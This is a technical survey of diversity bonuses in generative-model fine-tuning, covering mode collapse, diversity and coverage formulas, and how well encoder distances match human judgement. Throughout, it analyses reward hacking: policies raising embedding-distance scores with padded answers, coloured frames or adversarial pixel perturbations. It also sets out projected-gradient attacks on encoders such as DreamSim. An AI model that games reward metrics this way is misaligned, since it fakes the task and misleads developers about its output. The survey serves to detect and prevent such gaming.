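# Can policies game diversity bonuses scored by frozen feature extractors?

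## Diversity bonuses, frozen encoders and what counts as gaming

A generative model can answer one request in many ways, but repeated sampling often produces nearly the same output. Developers who want more variety can add a diversity bonus to the model's reward. A second neural network, which stays fixed, converts each output into a list of numbers, and the bonus rises as the distances between these lists increase. A model can sometimes increase the distances without producing variety that people can see and use, which is what developers want.

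An image generator asked for four versions of "a photo of a dog" may return four similar dogs. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt in one demonstration and sets of four images in most of its experiments. It passes the images through DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 turns each picture into a vector, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors. DINOv2 is a frozen encoder because it stays fixed while the images change.

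The usual way to compare two embeddings, e₁ and e₂, is cosine distance:

d(e₁, e₂) = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Four images make six pairs, and the simplest diversity score is the average of the six distances. Other formulas score the set as a whole.

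An optimiser then searches for changes that raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the outputs and receives the reward is called the policy. It may be an image generator, a language model or an agent acting in an environment. Training normally changes the policy's weights, but Harrington and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which the generator builds each image.

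### Why fine-tuned models repeat themselves

Much of the demand for diversity bonuses comes from what happens after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model against a quality reward, which may be a score from a network trained on human preferences or an automatic check of a maths answer. They often subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the version they started with. The policy π then maximises

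E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x) is the reward for output x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the best possible policy under this objective:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model would produce two dog pictures equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. As β approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring picture approaches one.

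A tiny preference can therefore almost eliminate an alternative that nobody dislikes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of someone who hardly cares which of two synonyms appears in a sentence. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human preferences, the optimal policy picks one of the words nearly all the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one option to the goal of maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

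Training also worsens the collapse, because a policy gets feedback only on outputs it samples. Once it has stopped drawing brown dogs, for example, it gets no feedback that could bring them back. Liu and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse separate from the objective.

They also measured how much diversity was lost when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. The normalised reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59, while diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.38 on a score built from DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Adding a KL penalty recovered little of the lost diversity, which ended at 0.42 with a reward of 0.55.

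The same thing happens in language models. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a quality reward alone. The average number of answers with distinct meanings per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The wording stayed almost as varied, with a measure of distinct four-word sequences falling only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

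Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, sometimes reduces diversity more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open language model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity when the examples came from two teacher models. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, even without a KL penalty, but they were also much less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity towards its target, depending on the model and the data. The formula above describes an optimum, and real training runs may stop well short of it.

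Developers have practical reasons to want the variety back. People who ask for story ideas or design options want a choice. During training, a policy that tries different things is more likely to find a better strategy. Variety also helps when a system samples many answers and takes a majority vote. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo versions that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, while the other gained 7%.

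A diversity bonus rewards outputs only for differing from one another. Some developers instead use a coverage term, which scores how well the outputs match or fill the region of feature space occupied by reference data. Liu and colleagues mention a related earlier method, by Miao and colleagues, that rewards diversity using a set of unbiased reference images. A coverage term should be harder to satisfy with junk outputs, since the encoder should place them far from the reference data, but this protection is lost if the encoder places them nearby.

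### Training on groups of samples

Many methods that add a diversity bonus to training are based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and a reward function scores each of them. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can change the policy.

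If four dog pictures receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce exactly the same advantages. In the second case, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences that may be noise. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out this step reduces the over-optimisation of image rewards.

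A diversity bonus suits groups of outputs because measuring distance takes at least two. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the spread of a group's embeddings to the quality reward. Li and colleagues instead multiply quality by diversity, so a varied but worthless answer gets no reward.

The KL penalty in these methods is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. It heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would almost never produce, which gives some protection against bizarre results. It does much less to stop the policy from losing behaviors that the reference model has. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares this usual "reverse" form with a "forward" form that averages over the reference model's outputs. In its experiments, the policy kept several styles of solution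 with the forward form but only one with the reverse form.

### Three things a rising score can mean

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Under the stricter definition used by He and colleagues, a proxy reward is hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference model. In their image-generation example, the model was rewarded for legible lettering. After 600 steps of plain GRPO, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but a separate aesthetic score had dropped from 5.07 to 4.67 and the images had become noisy, with blurred backgrounds. With a diversity bonus, embedding distance is the proxy and useful variety is the goal. The looser definition fits this case better, because a policy can inflate the distance without giving users any more or less useful variety.

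Optimising a diversity bonus may produce real variation, meaning differences that people notice and that matter for the task. Harrington and colleagues report images of dogs and other subjects that vary in shape, pose, colour and background. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend a city for a trip. Trained on the quality reward alone, it named Tokyo 97 times in 100. With one form of their bonus, it named 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45 mentions and Chiang Mai with 22.

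The encoder can also detect variation that is easy to produce but has no value for the task. A hypothetical image example is four pictures of the same dog in the same pose, each in a different coloured frame. In text, Chen and colleagues found that a model could spread the embeddings apart by adding irrelevant material after the correct answer to a maths problem.

Adversarial variation exploits the encoder itself. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a network's output changes a great deal while a person sees little difference. Such attacks work on image encoders. In hypothetical examples, a policy could return four near-identical images of a dog, each with a faint pixel pattern that sends its embedding in a different direction, or four replies that all recommend Tokyo, each ending in a different string of odd characters that shifts the sentence embedding.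 The closest evidence is less direct. Image generators have exploited reward models with extreme saturation and visual noise, as He and colleagues note, and Liu and colleagues warn that noisy, low-quality images can earn exaggerated diversity rewards.

Whether variation is real or superficial depends on the task. Coloured frames are useful to someone choosing a colour scheme. Different wordings of one story plot may help an editor but not a reader who wants a new plot. In Olmo 3, a measure of varied wording on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A bonus for varied wording would have strongly rewarded this change despite the drop in semantic diversity.

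### Telling them apart

The most direct evidence comes from showing people two sets of outputs, without saying which method made which, and asking which set is more varied. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 18 prompts and four responses from each model. If the encoder score has risen but people see no added variety, adversarial variation is the likely explanation. However, people will notice coloured frames and padded answers, so researchers also have to ask whether the differences are useful, or they will count superficial variation as a success.

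Checking with a held-out encoder is quicker and cheaper. Researchers optimise against one network and measure the result with another, because a trick fitted to the first should often fail on the second. The check is weaker when the two networks are closely related. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) uses DINOv2 as the frozen encoder in optimisation and reports three diversity measures. LPIPS uses an unrelated network, while the version of DreamSim uses DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The Vendi Score is computed from DINOv2 features, so it provides little evidence about gaming. Even a fully separate encoder will tend to register padding as diversity, since the added text really is different.

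The remaining check is task quality, meaning whether the maths is right, the image fits the prompt or people prefer the output. A sharp drop can reveal images that have dissolved into noise, but quality can also fall when the diversity is real. CADS, a sampling method that Liu and colleagues include for comparison, optimises no encoder score, so gaming cannot explain its results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the DreamSim diversity score from 0.75 to 0.78, while the PickScore reward fell from 0.27 to 0.23. Conversely, Olmo 3's fully trained versions beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons but had 63% less semantic diversity. Restoring the base model's range might well lose some of that quality, even without gaming.

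Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct outputs only, 83% of the decline remained on a test of instruction following, so the model's correct outputs had become less varied. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% remained, because most of the earlier variety came from wrong programs. A bonus that brought those programs back would raise the diversity score but lower quality, and people would notice the added variety without wanting it. Measuring diversity only among correct answers avoids this problem, but it would not have caught the padded maths solutions, which were correct.

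## How embeddings are turned into a diversity score

An encoder turns each output into a vector, and a formula then combines the vectors into one diversity score for the whole set. Different formulas rank the same sets differently. Some reach their maximum on sets that nobody would call varied, even if the encoder is perfect, meaning that embeddings lie far apart exactly when people see a large difference between the outputs.

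*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) examines 14 formulas and distinguishes between using them to compare sets and using them as optimisation targets. A formula can rank two mediocre sets wrongly and still have a sensible maximum. The maximum matters most when the formula is used as a reward, although a real policy usually stops short of it.

### Average distance

The mean pairwise distance of n outputs is

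D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show the weakness of average pairwise distance with 16 points in a unit square. Stacking four points on each corner gives an average of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more evenly spread arrangement scores 0.71. A policy that maximised this score would produce four distinct outputs, each repeated four times, and leave the middle of the space empty.

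Cosine distance has a milder version of the same problem. For four unit vectors whose sum is s, the mean pairwise distance is (16 − |s|²)/12, so it reaches its maximum of 4/3 whenever the vectors sum to zero. Two vectors pointing north and two pointing south sum to zero, and so do four pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Both sets get the same score, although the first contains only two distinct outputs.

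During training, a policy samples its outputs independently, and the expected cosine distance between two samples is 1 − |μ|², where μ is the policy's average embedding. If the policy produces two outputs with opposite embeddings equally often, μ is zero and the score is already at its maximum, so a third kind of output can't raise it. If similarities never fall below zero, m equally common and unrelated kinds of output score 1 − 1/m, so each new kind raises the score, but by less each time. Going from two kinds to four adds 0.25, while going from ten to twenty adds 0.05. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) count this loss of sensitivity among the main faults of average distance.

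### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Stacking stops paying if the score uses only the distance from each output to its closest neighbour:

N = (1/n) · Σᵢ min d(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the minimum taken over j ≠ i

The two opposite pairs now score 0 and the tetrahedron scores 4/3. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider such formulas reasonable to optimise because maximising them pushes the closest points apart until the points fill the space evenly. The formulas are worse at comparing imperfect sets. For example, 16 points that form eight pairs of duplicates score 0, while 15 points stacked in one corner with a single point elsewhere score slightly more.

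If a policy still produces many duplicates, the easiest way for it to raise its score is to move their embeddings slightly apart. Larger gains require outputs in parts of the embedding space that the policy doesn't yet use, and much of that space may be unused because the outputs there are worthless.

The choice between all distances and the nearest ones also matters when a policy compares each output with everything it has produced before. In automated red teaming, a policy writes prompts that try to draw unsafe replies from another model, and developers want many kinds of attack. Curiosity Red Teaming, an earlier method, rewards a prompt for low average similarity to all previous prompts. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) shows that this reward fails to discourage repetition as the history grows. A policy can find an outlier, a prompt unlike nearly all the others, and repeat it. The copy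 matches one earlier prompt but is far from the rest, so it earns almost the same reward. By the paper's derivation, an exact repetition after t prompts lowers the reward by at most 2/(t + 1), or 0.0002 after 10,000 prompts.

Their fix averages the similarity over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. Each copy of a prompt becomes one of those 16 for the next copy, replacing a less similar prompt. After 16 copies, all 16 are copies, and the reward is close to its minimum.

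Zhao and colleagues compared the two rewards at nearly the same attack success rate, about 69%. Averaging over the whole history produced a larger mean semantic distance (0.411 against 0.391), as expected, since the policy was trained on that quantity. It scored lower on a measure of varied wording (0.896 against 0.964). It also scored lower on a second semantic measure (0.117 against 0.123), but that gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the comparison provides little evidence about variety of meaning. There is somewhat better evidence from adding the 16-neighbour reward to Curiosity Red Teaming itself, where the second semantic measure rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at roughly similar success rates.

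### Volume and effective number

Other formulas treat the set as a whole. They start from a matrix L of cosine similarities between every pair of outputs, with ones on the diagonal. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. A single duplicate flattens the shape, so its volume is zero. The volume is also zero when the vectors all differ but span fewer dimensions than there are vectors. For example, the four vectors of the tetrahedron span only three dimensions.

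Chen and colleagues build their bonus from the logarithm of this determinant. The logarithm makes it easiest to earn reward by slightly separating near-duplicates. For two outputs with similarity c, log det(L) equals log(1 − c²). Lowering c from 0.999 to 0.99, a barely visible change, raises the score by 2.3. Turning two closely related outputs into unrelated ones, by lowering c from 0.9 to 0, raises it by only 1.7.

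The logarithm also falls without limit as the volume approaches zero, which destabilises training. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use log det(L + I). The same two changes in similarity now earn 0.006 and 0.23, a much better ratio. When they cut the weight on I from 1 to 0.1 in one experiment, diversity surged and average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

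Volume also grows with the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of each of four embeddings multiplies det(L) by 256 without changing their directions. Chen and colleagues normalise their embeddings to length one, so a policy cannot raise the score by lengthening them.

The Vendi score uses the same matrix differently. Friedman and Dieng divide L by n and take its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to one. The score is

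VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score equals 1 when all n outputs are identical and n when every pair has a similarity of zero, so it works as an effective number of distinct outputs. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of output doubles the score.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend it to a family with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

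The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. Low orders give more weight to rare items, but they are also more sensitive to small differences between items of the same kind. Take four pictures in which every pair has a similarity of 0.96. One eigenvalue is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each. The score is 3.25 at order 0.1, 1.18 at order 1 and 1.03 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts. For evaluation, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. If a low-order score were used as a reward, four nearly identical pictures would receive a high reward. The scores are differentiable, so an optimiser can use their gradients directly.

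The table applies the main formulas to sets of four unit vectors.

| Set | Mean cosine distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical vectors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Two tight clusters, opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Regular tetrahedron | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.54 |
| Four orthogonal vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.77 |

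The last two scores are no higher for the opposite clusters than for four identical vectors. With plain cosine similarity, both formulas treat vectors that point in opposite directions as identical because they lie on the same line. The Vendi score can therefore fall when outputs move apart. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle further from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

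The easiest way to raise either score is to vary the outputs along a new direction in embedding space, whether or not that direction matters for the task. In the hypothetical set of dog pictures, frame colour counts as much as breed if the two shift the embeddings equally.

Chen and colleagues compared an average with a determinant in their city-recommendation experiment, taking 100 answers from each trained model. The last column below shows the Vendi score the answers would get if any two different cities had a similarity of zero.

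| Reward | Cities named | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7; Krakow, Kanazawa, Ottawa, Nashville, Tokyo, Bangkok and Singapore 1 each | 4.6 |

With the pairwise bonus, two cities, New Orleans and Asheville, made up 85% of the answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the formula, since two widely separated clusters are enough for a high average distance. The explanation fits the algebra, but both cities are in the American South, so it is odd that they would be the extremes. The reasons included in the responses may also have contributed to the distances. The determinant did better, but three of its eleven cities still accounted for 86 answers, and seven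 appeared only once. The experiment covers a single prompt, so it illustrates the difference between the formulas but doesn't show how large that difference usually is.

A set score must also be converted into a separate reward for each output before GRPO can use it. Chen and colleagues credit each output with the amount by which log det(L + I) would fall without it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same leave-one-out method in *SetPO*, but their set score is the average of −log(1 + mᵢ), where mᵢ is the mean similarity of output i to the others. They prove that an output's credit falls whenever its similarity to any other output rises. The logarithm makes the score more sensitive to similarity for the most unusual outputs, though its slope is only twice as steep at mᵢ = 0 as at mᵢ = 1. Both methods give the most credit to outputs unlike the rest of their group, so they can reward nonsense,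 which is often unlike the other outputs.

### Formulas that meet basic requirements

Mironov and Prokhorenkova turn these failures into three requirements. Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever some distance grows and none shrinks. Uniqueness requires the score to rise when a new item replaces a duplicate. Continuity requires the score not to jump when distances change slightly. Average distance violates uniqueness, and the Vendi score and the determinant violate both uniqueness and monotonicity. None of the 14 formulas meets all three requirements.

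They then construct two formulas that do. For each subset size, one of them multiplies the pairwise distances within every subset of that size and keeps the largest product. The score is the sum of these products. With cosine distance, the opposite clusters score 2, the orthogonal vectors 3 and the tetrahedron 9.3. Computing the score is NP-hard and so impractical for large sets, but a training group of eight outputs has only 247 subsets of two or more.

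*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that also works for large sets, provided that the distances are Euclidean. It places a rounded hill with a volume of one on each embedding, and the score is the total volume the hills cover, with overlaps counted once. Duplicates therefore add nothing. For two points at distance r, the score is 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), where σ sets the width of the hills. The score rises from 1 towards 2 as the points separate. A randomised method estimates it in time proportional to the number of points and dimensions.

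Ban and colleagues also show that the older formulas fail even when distances are Euclidean. Suppose two points are at 0 on a line and two are at ½, and one of the points at ½ moves to ¼. This separates two duplicates, so uniqueness requires the score to rise. The new formula's score does rise, but average distance and the Vendi score both fall because the point is now closer to the pair at 0.

The experiments test the formula as a measurement, and none trains a policy on it. A reward that satisfies monotonicity would also increase whenever distance does, including when the added distance comes from padding an answer. The requirements rule out perverse arrangements of points, but they don't ensure that the answers those points represent are worth anything.

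### Recall and coverage

Reference data should protect a coverage term against junk outputs, but the usual version of recall does not deliver this. As *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines it, each generated embedding gets a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of reference embeddings that fall inside at least one ball:

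recall = (reference items inside any generated ball) / (all reference items)

Isolated outputs have distant neighbours and therefore large balls. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) shows that the balls around generated outliers can enclose reference data that look nothing like them. A policy could exploit this by generating a few bizarre images whose embeddings are far apart, even if the encoder makes no errors. Raising k enlarges the balls further.

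An even spread can have the same effect. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (2024) adapts recall to models that predict where a photograph was taken. On OSV-5M, a large dataset of photographs with known locations, a uniform distribution over the globe has a recall of 0.98, even though it doesn't depend on the photographs.

Naeem and colleagues propose drawing the balls around the reference items instead:

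coverage = (reference balls that contain a generated item) / (all reference balls)

The policy can no longer enlarge the balls, and outputs far from all reference data add nothing to the score. Unusual reference items still have large balls, however, so an output can count as covering one without closely resembling it. In dense regions, the balls overlap. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that a few outputs there can lie inside many balls, after which further outputs may not raise the score. If ten reference photographs of dogs are similar enough, one generated image of a dog can cover all ten. The easiest strategy for a policy is therefore to produce one typical output for each crowded region.

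*CADMA* (2026) closes this loophole by matching each generated item to at most one reference item whose ball contains it. The score is the largest possible number of matches divided by the number of reference items, so the single dog now scores one tenth. *CADMA* also caps every ball's radius at the average, which limits the influence of unusual reference items.

In one test, the researchers gradually moved generated samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh, which lowered the correct score from 1 to 1/7. Across this and three similar tests, on synthetic data and small photographs, recall and ordinary coverage were both wrong by about 0.21 on average, and the matched score by 0.03. The researchers altered these samples by hand, which is an easier test than facing a policy that searches for weaknesses. Even the matched score only requires an output to land somewhere inside a ball.

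Other recall and coverage formulas also have faults. *Position* (2025) tested the existing fidelity and diversity metrics with simple sanity checks that had fixed pass criteria, and every metric failed many of the checks. Recall and coverage do at least count individual items, whereas the Fréchet distance compares only the averages and covariances of two sets of features.

### When a score reaches its ceiling

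A set of n unit vectors cannot have a Vendi score above n, and log det(L + I) cannot exceed n · log 2. Recall and coverage cannot exceed 1. A score cannot distinguish between sets that reach its maximum. For example, four unrelated pictures have the maximum Vendi score of 4, and so do four unrelated patches of noise.

Small groups reach the score's ceiling at low levels of variety. If a policy chooses at random among 50 equally likely and unrelated outputs, a group of four contains no repeats 88% of the time. With 500 outputs, this rises to 99%, so a tenfold increase in variety hardly changes the average score. At the ceiling, every output also gets the same leave-one-out credit, so the bonus no longer favours any of them. Just below the ceiling, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify the small remaining differences.

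Naeem and colleagues calculate the coverage expected when generated and reference data come from the same distribution. With large samples of equal size, it approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5. This is a useful benchmark because it is below the maximum of 1. A policy that scores 0.99 under the same conditions covers the reference data better than a fresh sample of real data would, which is a reason to suspect that it has learned to place its outputs to suit the metric.

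### What the distances leave out

Mironov and Prokhorenkova define a diversity measure as a function of the distances between objects. Under this definition, four pictures of different dogs and four pictures of static get the same score if their distances are the same. A better formula changes which arrangement of points scores highest, but the score still doesn't depend on what the points represent. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality.

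A perfect encoder would not solve this problem, because a correct distance includes variation that is easy for a policy to produce. An imperfect encoder also allows adversarial variation. Chen and colleagues list their method's dependence on embedding quality as a limitation, and every other formula here has the same dependence.

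## How well encoder distances match human judgement, and how they can be attacked

Encoder distances can depart from human judgement in two ways. An encoder has excess sensitivity when its embeddings move a long way although people see little or no change, so the bonus rewards false diversity. It has excess invariance when people see a clear change but the embeddings hardly move, so the bonus fails to reward real diversity. The same encoder can have both faults, for different kinds of change. Tests on ordinary images mostly find excess invariance, while deliberate attacks reveal extreme sensitivity.

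### Agreement on ordinary images

For years, researchers evaluated image generators with features from Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared such measurements with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They mixed images from 41 generators with real training images and asked more than 1,000 paid participants whether each one was real or fake. They used the 207,000 answers to calculate the participants' error rate for each generator, which is higher when the generator's images look more real.

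No common metric computed from Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate, except on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures. Replacing Inception with a large version of DINOv2 largely fixed the problem for the Fréchet distance. Heat maps suggest that the improvement comes from which parts of a picture each encoder responds to. The regions that most affected the Inception score were usually outside the face in portraits and confined to a single object in bedrooms, while DINOv2 responded to the main objects and the overall structure. A bonus based on Inception might therefore give a generator very little reward for drawing different people.

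The participants judged realism, so their answers don't show whether DINOv2 distances match what people consider varied. But Stein and colleagues found one way a diversity score can mislead on ordinary images. They ran the image generator DiT with strong guidance, which makes each picture more typical of the requested category. Pictures within a category became visibly more alike, yet the Vendi score of the whole collection rose with almost every encoder. The score mostly reflected how distinct the categories were from one another, and it correctly fell when computed within each category.

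Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people about diversity directly, starting with test sets whose answers were known. One set showed the same kind of flower in eight colours, and another showed eight kinds of flower, all red. Colour was the attribute being tested, so the first set counted as more diverse. When the question didn't mention colour, annotators gave the expected answer only 27% of the time for sets of eight, which is no better than guessing. Naming the attribute raised this to 53%, and asking annotators to count the colours before answering raised it to 78%.

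The annotators are hardly to blame for the low score when no attribute is named, since both sets are varied. But a diversity bonus has the same problem, because its formula doesn't name an attribute either.

In their main study, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five image generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and colour. Five annotators judged each pair of eight-image sets and agreed closely with one another. Leaving out ties, the Vendi score picked the same set as the annotators about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to about 80% on the quarter of comparisons where the annotators' counts differed by more than four between the two sets.

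The choice of encoder made no significant difference on the full data. The encoders tested included Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. None of them reliably predicted when people would call two sets equally diverse, and all scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results suggest that encoder distances can detect a generator that keeps drawing nearly the same picture, but are poor at finer comparisons. This limits their use as a reward, which usually has to compare outputs from one policy that often differ only slightly. Averaging helps somewhat. When the researchers combined results across all the concepts, no encoder reversed a significant human ranking of two generators. However, averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, so an optimiser can still exploit an encoder that consistently overrates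 one kind of change.

Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the encoder which attribute matters, using networks that take an image and a question together. Asking about the relevant attribute did not consistently work better than asking an irrelevant question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full multimodal language model, did much better. When told to count the values of the attribute, it outscored the human annotators on the test sets with known answers.

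### How much variety encoders find in real photographs

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, tested encoders without human raters. Their Image Retrieval Score matches each image in a test collection to its nearest neighbour among the training images:

IRS = (distinct training images matched at least once) / (all training images)

A generator that repeats itself keeps matching the same few training images, so it scores low. If each of N training images were equally likely to be the match, the expected score for n test images would be 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. With twice as many test images as training images, this is 86%.

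Real photographs fell well short of this, scoring 67% on ImageNet with DINOv2 or CLIP and 60% with Inception. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the encoders squeeze real images into too small a region of feature space, which would be excess invariance. But the encoders are responsible for only part of the gap, because the ideal is too strict. Points scattered at random along a line, with no encoder involved, would reach only 75%, because points with more empty space around them attract more matches.

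A higher score doesn't mean a better encoder either. An untrained Inception network with random weights scored 71%, more than DINOv2. It tended to match pictures by rough composition, pairing a dog on a white background with a child on a beach because their outlines were similar. Its distances capture plenty of variety, but not the kind people usually mean.

The encoders also differed on which images were alike. At least five of the nine encoders gave the same nearest neighbour for only 3.4% of ImageNet images. In those cases, DINOv2 matched the majority 93% of the time and Inception 74%. Many images have several reasonable neighbours, so some of these differences are harmless. Still, a policy that spreads its outputs in one encoder's space may not do so in another's, even without adversarial changes. A majority of encoders can also be wrong, so matching the majority doesn't replace human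 judgement.

On heart ultrasound videos, encoders trained to recognise whether two frames came from the same video scored 81% and 82%, while general-purpose encoders scored between 57% and 73%. The general-purpose encoders probably didn't encode some differences between patients that the specialised ones did.

Dombrowski and colleagues correct for the shortfall by dividing a generator's score by the score of real images. When they removed ImageNet categories from a test collection, the corrected score fell almost in proportion to the share of categories left, whereas ordinary coverage stayed far too high when few remained. By this measure, the best of the ImageNet generators they tested reached 77% of the diversity of its training data. The division corrects the average level of the score, but a policy rewarded with the corrected score would still earn nothing for variety that the encoder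 doesn't distinguish.

### How an attack on an encoder works

An attacker starts with an image x and looks for a small change δ that moves its embedding as far as possible:

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)|², subject to |δ| ≤ ε

Here f is the frozen encoder and ε is the limit on the size of the change δ. That size is commonly measured by either the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, or the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

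An l2 budget of 1.0 is tiny for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If they range from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the budget evenly, each number changes by about 0.0026, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which here climbs towards a larger distance:

1. Start with a tiny random δ. At exactly zero the distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so there is no direction to follow.
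2. Compute the embedding of x + δ and the gradient g, which shows how the squared distance would respond to a change in each pixel. The encoder's weights stay fixed.
3. Take a short step of size α. With an l2 budget, add α · g/|g| to δ. With an l∞ budget, add α · sign(g), which changes every pixel by the same amount in its most effective direction.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. With an l2 budget, multiply it by ε/|δ|. With an l∞ budget, cut every pixel's change back to the range from −ε to ε.
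5. Clip x + δ to valid pixel values, and return to step 2.

The attack works because an encoder has many inputs. The change to any one pixel barely affects a feature, but tens of thousands of these changes can all push the feature in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly cancel out.

### Attacks on DreamSim and LPIPS

DreamSim should be hard to attack, since its developers trained it on human judgements of similarity. It joins the embeddings of three networks: DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked it on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images with an l2 budget of 1.0. The attack raised the mean distance between an image and its copy from 0 to about 0.6. In examples from a related attack, the altered copies looked the same as the originals, but were as far from them in DreamSim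 as pictures of quite different things.

*OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, measures diversity as the mean pairwise DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt. A set made up of one picture and slightly altered copies of it could score well.

The same researchers also tested whether an attack could make DreamSim disagree with people. They used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw a reference image and two variations and chose the variation closer to the reference. The attacker changed only the reference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each metric still matched the human choice at different l2 budgets.

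| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
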